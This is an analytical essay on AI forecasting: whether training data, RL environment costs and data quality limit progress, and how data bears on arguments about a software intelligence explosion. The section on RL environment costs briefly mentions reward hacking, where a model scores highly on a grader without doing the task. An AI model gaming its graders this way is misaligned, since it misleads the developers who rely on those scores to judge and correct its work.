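If training a model on maths and programming also made it good at accounting, its developer would need hardly any accounting tasks. If skills don't carry over, the developer needs training environments for every important part of every job. Forethought judges that skills from reinforcement learning still carry over only to a fairly limited extent, and concludes that even automating AI research might require building data for most parts of a researcher's work.

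Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems helped with programming but didn't bring a general improvement.

They explain this as a change in which strategies a model prefers. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. That helps when a new task suits the favoured strategies and hurts when it needs one that training has made rare. The trained models usually solved more maths problems than the original models on the first attempt, but often fewer when given 1,024 attempts at each. On tasks that are very hard for the original model, training can also improve results with many attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, maths training raised Qwen's success rate from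 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

Other results are more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on programming puzzles the models wrote themselves, which raised their maths scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports good results on tool-use tests whose environments and tools the model had never practised with. In *Skill2Env* (2026), training on only 1,500 examples from synthetic environments raised a model's average score on seven agent benchmarks from 36.6 to 45.0, although the model learned by imitating those examples rather than by trial and error.

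Most of these successes involve transfer between similar kinds of work. Careful step-by-step reasoning helps with both programming puzzles and maths problems, and an agent that has learned to use one set of software tools can learn another more easily. Skills carry over less well when the new task needs specialist knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model matches leading closed models on standard agent benchmarks but trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that require expertise.

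There is less evidence about work that is hard to score, because benchmarks need scores just as training does. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that even in programming, many solutions may pass the tests while some are much better designed than others. Developers can have another model grade such work against a written list of criteria, as DeepSeek did for some of its search tasks. This lets them train models on more kinds of work, but someone who knows what good work looks like has to write the criteria, and the model being trained may learn to get high grades without doing the job well.

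Forethought also argues that AI could eventually overcome the shortage of data. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning method can master both games. If AI systems improved AI software quickly enough to discover a learning method as data-efficient as a person's, they wouldn't need many examples of each job. Forethought expects most work in competitive industries to be automated within about a year of that discovery. The argument applies less to the years before the discovery, when developers still have to use current methods to automate AI research. Forethought considers data bottlenecks plausible during that period.

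### What tasks and environments cost

Most published prices come from people in the industry. Suppliers have a reason to make their products look valuable, but Barber and Denain also spoke to researchers on the buying side, who gave similar prices per task.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
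| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

The price of $20,000 per website copy originally came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. A hundred copies would cost only $2 million, and a developer can reuse them for later models. An exclusive licence costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

Total spending on RL environments is much larger, though still small next to spending on compute. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The ratio is about 5%, but the two companies differ in size, and the $1 billion was a plan under discussion.

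Model-written tasks are far cheaper than human-made ones. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), several automatic methods each used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. At $15 per million tokens, each environment costs less than 50 cents, at least 400 times cheaper than the human-made tasks in the table. This estimate excludes the cost of running the checks, and the model-written tasks may also be less useful.

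Erdil and colleagues argue that buying cheap training tasks wastes more money than it saves. They estimate that the compute for each task costs $480, based on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model. If a developer uses each task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Buying a $100 task to save money would then make little sense if its poor quality wasted most of that compute. They expected developers to be paying a few thousand dollars per task by about August 2026, and to rely less on automatically generated tasks.

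Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it would benefit if developers believed this. The authors also know compute-based forecasting well, since they worked on the Direct Approach and GATE. Their basic point is sound, because a task with a faulty grader can waste compute worth far more than the task cost. The interviewees whom Barber and Denain quote shared this worry. Their main quality concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, and they said that preventing it takes many rounds of revision.

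How much a developer should spend on a task depends on how much better an expensive task is, which Erdil and colleagues don't measure. The right amount may not be close to what the developer spends on compute to train with the task. Wei and colleagues' model learned more from bugs it had made itself than from human-written tasks. DeepSeek and the developers of Qwen have also relied more on producing tasks automatically. The $480 may also be too high, because the price xAI charged its customers can include a profit.

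### Would a tenth of the compute budget be enough?

Kokotajlo's example budgeted $1 billion for experts and $10 billion for compute. At current prices, $1 billion buys 500,000 to 5 million tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 85,000. But a developer with that much compute could also use far more tasks than DeepSeek did.

The share of the budget that data needs can be estimated from three numbers. Let r be the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning, p the price of a task, and c the compute that the developer spends on each task over its lifetime. Spending on tasks, as a fraction of all spending on compute, is then

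r × p / c.

The next table uses Mechanize's $2,400 for c.

| Price per task | Reinforcement learning takes 10% of compute | Reinforcement learning takes 50% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.8% | 4% |
| $2,000 | 8% | 42% |
| $20,000 | 83% | 417% |

DeepSeek's spending on reinforcement learning had passed 10% of its pretraining cost by late 2025. At about that level, a tenth of the compute budget pays for enough tasks even at $2,000 each. If reinforcement learning grows to half of all compute, a tenth pays for enough tasks only if they cost about $480 or less each. A lower value of c raises every share in the table, so if the compute for a task costs a fifth of Mechanize's estimate, the shares are five times as high.

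These figures estimate how many tasks are needed to use the available chips fully, which is different from how many are needed to cover the economy. Suppose the work to be automated consists of 1,000 occupations, and each needs as many tasks as DeepSeek used for repairing software. At $2,000 per task, the total is about $49 billion, more than twice OpenAI's projected spending on research compute. At $200, it is about $5 billion. The total would be lower if occupations shared skills, and higher if most were harder than programming to turn into scored tasks.

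Recording people at work has a similar range of costs. Paying 1,000 people for four months at a salary of $100,000 a year would cost $33 million, so covering 1,000 occupations would cost $33 billion. People doing their normal jobs might agree to be recorded for much less. At a tenth of their wages, the total would be about $3 billion, but their employers would also have to agree. Forethought notes that many companies regard this data as their main advantage over competitors, and that AI suppliers now win their business by promising never to train on it.

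Kokotajlo claimed only that a tenth of a compute budget would pay for the data needed for one transformative task. His argument holds up well for a field such as AI research, where developers employ the experts, control the workplace and can check many of the results by running code. The same share of the budget looks much less certain to pay for data on the whole economy.

The work also takes time, even with enough money. To finish the work in Kokotajlo's example in one year instead of five, a developer would have to manage 10,000 people and check their work. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main obstacle to growth is managing experts and maintaining quality, while finding experts isn't especially hard.

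### Data as a share of the budget

A compute-based model can include data that developers can buy. Davidson's effective compute is proportional to the money spent on it, so if a share φ of the combined budget for compute and data goes to environments and experts, the forecaster multiplies effective compute by 1 − φ. Even a large share changes the forecast date very little. If developers spent half the budget on data, effective compute would halve, which would delay a milestone by about seven months if compute grows tenfold every two years.

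The share can stay constant as budgets grow if Erdil and colleagues are right that spending per task will rise at the same rate as compute. It would have to rise if experts became scarcer, or if developers moved from programming to jobs where a good grader costs more. It could fall if models wrote and checked more of the tasks. A forecaster can represent any of these cases with a price that changes over time.

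The forecaster also has to add a delivery time, whatever the value of φ, because developers who order data only when they can afford the compute must still wait for the data to arrive. Early spending on environments is therefore more informative than the total spent by the time the largest training runs begin.

Treating data as a share of the developer's budget works best when developers know what to buy, such as another 100,000 software tasks. It works poorly when nobody has worked out how to score a skill, or when employers won't allow recordings at any price the developer can pay. A forecaster who puts a price on that data assumes it will be for sale.

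## How much "algorithmic progress" is really better data?

Each year, developers need several times less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Forecasters usually call this algorithmic progress, but the usual measurements don't separate better algorithms from better training data. In the most direct attempt to separate the two, better data accounted for about two thirds of the gain, though only in small models. So effective compute probably already includes years of improvement in data, and a forecaster who extends its trend assumes that improvement will continue.

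### Measuring progress in compute

To measure the trend, researchers need to know how much compute went into each model, how capable it is and when it came out. The simplest method is to pick a test score and see how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. If one developer reaches the score with 10²⁴ FLOP and another matches it a year later with 2.5 × 10²³, compute efficiency has risen fourfold.

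Few models score close to any given level, so one unusual pair can distort the result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

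Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more of the available evidence. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale and then fitted

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k is the amount by which capability rises with compute when nothing else about the training changes. They estimated it at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. b is the part of capability that compute doesn't explain. Among the most capable models, it rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The answer depends heavily on k. The three Llama families give central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

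Better data affects this number through b. Ho and colleagues estimated k from models that share a "training recipe", their term for algorithms and data together. A developer raises b by filtering web pages more carefully or paying experts to write out solutions, just as it does by finding a better way to adjust the model's parameters.

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of what is called algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but is far more capable. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to training data that is more plentiful and much closer to the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions.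 Some of the measured progress may therefore come from preparing models for benchmarks and carry over poorly to other work. Millidge was writing from experience, without measurements, and suggested testing the claim by training old and new architectures on old and new datasets.

Distillation complicates the measurement further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, but developers don't always disclose distillation.

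### Methods that work better at scale

An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated the gain at about threefold a year, assuming that every developer had equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI says that correcting this assumption could change the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 2024 paper's 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023 to particular inventions. Starting from a small Transformer, the architecture that most current language models use, they replaced individual components with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over a pre-Transformer design called an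 LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as compute grows: the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to the Chinchilla rule. The Transformer's advantage rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold when the researchers set a lower target loss, and it reaches 352-fold when they extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. The Chinchilla rule contributes a factor of 3.7, and all the remaining methods they counted contribute a combined 2.6. The product of these factors is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The largest Transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude of compute.

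A reviewer of Davidson's takeoff report made a similar point in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. In published experiments on speech, the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.18. At that rate, going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would multiply the advantage by about 150. A model with a constant software multiplier would leave out this growth. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that estimates of progress in image recognition can vary about tenfold depending on whether researchers choose an easy or a hard target. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for methods whose advantage grows with scale and judged the effect negligible. But it relied on fits to existing models, which are weaker evidence than direct experiments because developers adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same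 time.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total. They estimated from other studies that better datasets had improved compute efficiency by up to threefold. They measured progress by how well models predict text, which misses much of the benefit of training on material that resembles exam questions. Data may explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between their total and the original figure of 22,000.

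### An experiment on old and new data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran something close to the experiment Millidge had suggested. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText (pages Reddit users had recommended) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, training was 12 times more efficient with the newest data than with the 2019 data, and 3.7 times more efficient with the newest recipe than with the 2019 recipe.

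Efficiency gains compound, so the fairest way to compare them is by their logarithms, which attribute about two thirds of the improvement to data. This split is approximate because the two separate gains multiply to 44-fold, while changing data and recipe together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

The experiment tests data quality but provides little evidence about quantity. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has 9 billion. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text too. A strict filter could even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times. Most of the newer collections are also selections from the same web archive, so their gains come from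 a finite stock of text.

On the other hand, the experiment leaves out the data that developers now put the most effort into, including expert demonstrations, synthetic text and RL environments. Data's share of recent progress could therefore be larger or smaller than two thirds.

These results conflict less with Gundlach and colleagues' than they appear to. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so Patel and Han started counting after the biggest architectural change had happened. They also tested question answering, where well-chosen data helps more than it does in predicting ordinary text. And their runs were small, so methods that help only in large runs would have looked unimportant.

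| Estimate | Yearly gain in compute efficiency | Treatment of data |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Included, not separated |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | Included, not separated |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1× to 50×) | Included, not separated |
| Epoch AI's best guess, with training after pretraining | 10× (2× to 50×) | Included, not separated |
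| Gundlach and colleagues, at frontier scale | 2.1× | Left out |
| Patel and Han, at small scale | 1.57× | 1.51× from data, 1.24× from recipes |

The estimates that separate out the effect of data or exclude it are the lowest, but they cover fewer kinds of improvement and rely on small experiments, so they don't show that the higher estimates are wrong.

### Saving compute can take more data

Compute efficiency and data efficiency can move in opposite directions, as they did in the switch to the Chinchilla rule. Training Gopher on about 300 billion tokens took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model a sixth of its size could reach the same loss with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP by training on about 890 billion tokens. That is half the compute and about three times the data. A researcher measuring compute would record a twofold improvement, but a developer with plenty of chips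 and only 300 billion tokens would be better off training the larger model.

Filtering can have a similar effect. A developer who keeps only the best tenth of a collection may train a better model with the same compute, but has a tenth as much text to train on.

The opposite happens with the ensembles that Kim and colleagues trained. These saved data but used far more compute than the standard recipe would have needed with fresh data, so the method looks like a step backwards when measured in compute alone.

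*Algorithmic progress in language models* tried to split its estimate of total progress, and attributed more of the gain to better use of data than to better use of parameters. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite this split as a reason to think that data won't become a bottleneck. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper and wrote Epoch AI's essay, now calls the split "pretty weak evidence". The uncertainty was very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

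### Extending the trend into the future

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and software progress adds another factor of three. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year and reaches 1,000 times today's level in about 2.6 years. If better data accounts for two thirds of the software gain, on a logarithmic scale, and data stops improving, software progress falls to 1.44-fold a year. Reaching the same level then takes 3.5 years, about 11 months longer.

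The delay grows with the distance to the milestone. Reaching a million times today's effective compute would take 5.1 years on the original trend and 7 years without the data gains, so the delay doubles to nearly two years. A fixed compute penalty would delay both milestones by the same amount. If developers run out of ways to improve their data, a forecaster should lower the growth rate of effective compute instead of raising the compute requirement once.

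A forecaster who wants to model data quality separately first has to subtract the past gains due to better data from the software trend. Otherwise the forecast counts them twice, once as better algorithms and again as better data.

Gains from better data may continue. According to Patel and Han, Ryan Greenblatt remarked that much of the progress in web datasets came from trying a filter, training a model and checking the scores. Automated researchers could do much of this work. If they do, data quality may improve faster than it has so far, at least until they have made most of the improvements possible with existing text.

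### Forethought's case that data won't stop acceleration

In an essay of 8 September 2026, Forethought extends software progress much further, into a period when AI systems do the research themselves. It asks whether limits on data would prevent a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems do research faster, while the number of chips stays roughly constant. Forethought counts the loop as starting when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. By its rough estimate, people and AI working together would at that point be improving software about three times as fast as before.

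The essay accepts that a shortage of data could delay that point, but its main claim is about what happens afterwards. It discusses each kind of shortage in turn.

Forethought argues that software progress doesn't depend on a growing dataset, because it means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. Researchers need more and more experiments to find improvements, but they can reuse the same data in each one. If the number of chips is fixed, a developer couldn't train on ever larger datasets anyway.

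Quality is a more serious problem. Forethought describes a "human-quality ceiling", the level of the best data that developers can easily derive from human experts or from things people have built. Below the ceiling, a developer can filter out bad examples, hire better experts or turn existing software into training tasks. Above it, AI systems have to make better examples than any they have seen, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time. They also have to design tasks that reward better work than anyone has yet produced. Forethought expects this to be possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but expects slower progress. It also says that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

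The coverage problem, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax", comes from the AI systems' own discoveries. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, as well as the paper that introduced it. When AI invents a replacement, there will be no such body of examples to learn from. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, because current models need many varied examples to learn a concept well. An AI system that matches human researchers on today's methods could therefore fall behind them on methods it has invented. Developers can generate the missing examples or find ways for models to learn from fewer, but both take time and compute.

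Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. In its example, the explosion would take 4 months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, then 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems stretched these periods to 6 months and 1.5 months, each step would take 50% longer, but the second would still be much faster than the first.

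### Does the handicap stay the same?

Forethought's example applies a constant penalty to time instead of compute. Its logic is sound, because multiplying every step by the same number can't turn acceleration into deceleration. The assumption to test is the essay's claim that the handicap is "the same at every stage".

In the example, the handicap could grow substantially without changing the conclusion. The later step would take one month without data problems. If the earlier step takes six months, progress still accelerates unless the handicap on the later step reaches six, which is four times the handicap on the earlier one. The margin is this wide only because the example starts with a fourfold acceleration.

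Researchers usually describe the underlying acceleration with r, the returns to software research. If doubling cumulative research effort doubles compute efficiency, r is one, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is two. Suppose research effort rises in proportion to compute efficiency, because better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how fast the data handicap would have to grow to cancel the acceleration.

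| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Growth in the handicap per doubling that cancels acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12% |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 59% |

According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r range from below one to above one. If r is 1.2, a handicap that grows by just over 12% with each doubling is enough to stop progress from accelerating. After ten doublings, that handicap would have only slightly more than tripled. Forethought's conclusion is therefore robust if the returns to software research are high, but fragile if they are only slightly above one.

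Cunningham and colleagues offer a more general way to examine the assumption, using elasticities, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without more chips or people if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, counting all the feedback. A constant handicap slows progress but leaves these percentages unchanged, which supports Forethought's reasoning. However, Cunningham and colleagues' model also treats data as a separate input to AI capabilities. If better algorithms can't make up for scarce data, each improvement in algorithms raises capabilities by less than the one before, and the feedback weakens.

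One of their examples shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, whose compute use adds up, and AI research improves only one of them. When both are equally efficient, a 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once it is nine times as efficient as the other, the same improvement adds only about 0.1%. Producing new training data could be the slow process, and the handicap from data would then keep growing until AI systems learned to produce data faster too.

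The margin matters because the feedback from AI capabilities to AI research doesn't look strong at present. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to increase AI research productivity by at least 15% to sustain acceleration. They estimate that the recent increase per point was about 9%, though they think it is rising.

Forethought assumes that the handicap above the human-quality ceiling is constant. That could be right, because a stronger model starts from a higher level and may need no more thinking than its predecessor did to improve on its own best work. But the handicap could grow if the work gets harder to check. A new training method can look good in a small run and fail in a large one, so confirming each new result could take more and more compute. Forethought doesn't measure either effect. It also describes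 a case in which progress could speed up once AI systems no longer depend on human examples. In that case, data becomes gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, so past trends already include the slowdown.

The paradigm tax should rise at first, because the first method that AI invents will differ from the human-written record in a few respects, and later methods may build on earlier ones that no person has written about. Forethought expects the tax to disappear once AI systems have found ways to learn new concepts from a few examples. Whether acceleration continues until then depends on how soon that happens. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* names Davidson, now a senior research fellow at Forethought, among those who expect it to happen quickly.

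### Has training become more data-efficient?

The least supported claim in Forethought's argument is that software progress already reduces the need for data. Forecasters extend trends that measure savings in compute, but a method can save compute by using more data, as the Gopher example shows. Forethought says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language model training has improved, and thinks a large part of the measured progress may have come from better data. If so, forecasts of an explosion may be extending gains that came partly from human experts and the web.

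In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that developers have made models more capable mostly by giving them more and better data, including expert examples for each separate skill, rather than by improving algorithms. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on about 165,000 times as many. Forethought puts the gap at five to six orders of magnitude.

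Evolution might account for some of the difference, as greghb argued about infants' brains. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to store the parameters of a trained frontier model. Evolution may have found a very good learning method, but people still have to do most of their learning within a lifetime. Patel adds that educated people can pick up a new programming language without hundreds of teachers, while trained models still need many examples for each new skill.

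A large gap between people and models doesn't show that the gap has stayed the same. Neither does the growth in training datasets, because developers deliberately use more data than they need in order to get smaller models. A direct test would train models on the same small dataset using each year's method, with as much compute as that method could use, and compare the results. Patel and Han's experiment fixed the compute instead, so it can't show whether the gap has changed. Newer methods for training on scarce text suggest that large gains are possible, but so far only in small models.

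Methods that help more at larger scale create another difficulty, which Forethought briefly discusses as a compute bottleneck. If algorithmic progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, r would also be halved, for instance from 1.5 to 0.75. Forethought accepts that this could prevent an explosion. Treating this slowdown as a compute problem is reasonable while the number of chips is fixed.

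Before then, while compute is still growing, the same methods also need more data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress since 2012 has raised compute efficiency only about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold for one of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the larger run needs roughly 950 times as much data as the smaller one. A developer with enough chips but too little data would lose some of the benefit of the extra compute and some of the algorithmic progress that appears only at that scale.

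Whitfill and colleagues already link algorithmic progress to compute in this way. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, they forecast that AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A forecaster could similarly link software progress to data, so that a data shortage would slow software progress as well as reduce the value of extra compute.

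## Which treatment does the record since 2022 support?

If a data shortage only raises the compute requirement, capability should have kept rising with effective compute as good text became scarce. Developers would have used a growing share of their chips to make data, by rewriting text or having models practise on scored tasks. Training would have become somewhat less efficient, to a similar degree across skills.

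If training data limits progress separately from compute, gains from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, should have shrunk once developers had used the best text. Spending should also have moved towards suppliers of expert work and RL environments, and progress should have been concentrated in areas where developers can make and check data cheaply.

AI kept improving quickly throughout the period. This rules out a separate data constraint only in its strictest form, in which all progress waits for more human text. Developers respond to a shortage under either treatment, so the returns to pretraining and the differences between skills are better tests than the overall pace of progress.

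### Peak data and GPT-4.5

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power would keep growing but that there is only one internet, so pretraining as developers knew it would end. He expected developers to keep making progress by turning to agents, synthetic data and models that use more compute on each answer.

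OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released two months later, seemed to confirm this. The company had put most of its effort into a larger pretrained model, and the result disappointed many users. Lockwood notes in *GPT-4.5* that the model cost 15 times as much per input token as GPT-4o and 10 times as much per output token, and calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws".

Some of GPT-4.5's developers discussed the model in a recorded conversation in April 2025. Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency, said that data becomes the bottleneck when compute keeps growing faster than data, and that developers would need new algorithms to learn more from the same text. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a written account of the conversation, also presents learning from limited new data as the key to further progress. Selsam described a limit on the standard method, but his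 remedy was to use more compute on each piece of data, which the compute-penalty treatment assumes developers can do.

Measurements from late 2026 make GPT-4.5 look less like a failure of pretraining. Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table gives some of these losses next to scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The figures come from a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

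| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

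The two companies' losses aren't comparable. The index scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on the index, so the extra pretraining helped. But o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although its pretrained model was almost no better than GPT-4o's. In Epoch AI's illustrative figures, OpenAI spent about $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on the training that followed. With newer methods for that later training, $2 million could give the same overall performance after only $20 million of pretraining. OpenAI could then build GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5 and outperform it on tasks such as coding.

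These results show that reinforcement learning had become a better use of money, which could be true whether or not OpenAI was short of text. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute or dataset. If the run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, training at 20 tokens per parameter would require about 41 trillion tokens. Under Villalobos and colleagues' assumptions, 13 to 52 trillion tokens of Common Crawl remain after filtering, so a shortage of good text is plausible.

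### The move to reasoning models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models such as o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. Progress sped up around the time these models appeared. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. It later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. A separate trend for reasoning models, with a one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast, fit those three best. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds it ironic that the faster trend began just as people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

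A compute-based forecast counts the tenfold saving in Epoch AI's GPT-4.5 example as algorithmic progress, so the forecaster need not mention data. But the new method also needed large sets of problems with checkable answers, which developers could collect or generate most easily in maths and programming. The move to reasoning models therefore fits both treatments, which differ over whether to count the new problems as data or as part of a better algorithm.

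The timing at individual companies gives a little more information. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that each company seems to have sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the acceleration depended on when each company adopted this training, which required tasks and graders as well as chips.

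A competing explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up Anthropic's own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily check either explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

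### Pretraining speeds up again

The strongest evidence against a hard limit on text is that pretraining started improving faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss in OpenAI's figures fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The slow period in pretraining could be explained by a shortage of good text, but also by a decision to spend compute elsewhere. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), OpenAI's pretrained models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all of the company's progress came from later stages of training. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built both on similar pretrained models and put its effort into reinforcement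 learning.

The faster fall in loss after early 2026 is harder to reconcile with a fixed supply of text that extra compute can't extend. Larger runs, better algorithms, better data or some mixture could have caused it, and OpenAI's chart can't separate these causes because it plots loss against the date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Testing the two treatments would also require the number of distinct tokens in each run.

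OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, and code is one of the easiest kinds of data to collect, generate and check. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from choices such as how much code to include. A developer that added more code would lower this loss without necessarily making the model better at predicting legal contracts or nurses' notes. The chart is therefore good evidence that data limits haven't stopped progress in programming, but much weaker evidence about text in general.

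The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the shape of the curve, though thezvi doubts that it is misleading.

Anthropic's figures follow a similar pattern, which makes a pure artefact less likely. The loss was 0.279 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025. It fell by 0.029 over the next 14 months and by another 0.025 in the seven months after that, counting internal models. The decline accelerated less than OpenAI's. 机器之心 notes from METR's analysis that capability has also accelerated less than the decline in OpenAI's loss. A forecaster therefore can't convert between loss and capability at a fixed rate.

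### Frontier models with less compute than expected

Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes compute for reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). For comparison, if training compute had grown fourfold a year from Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP in March 2022, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026.

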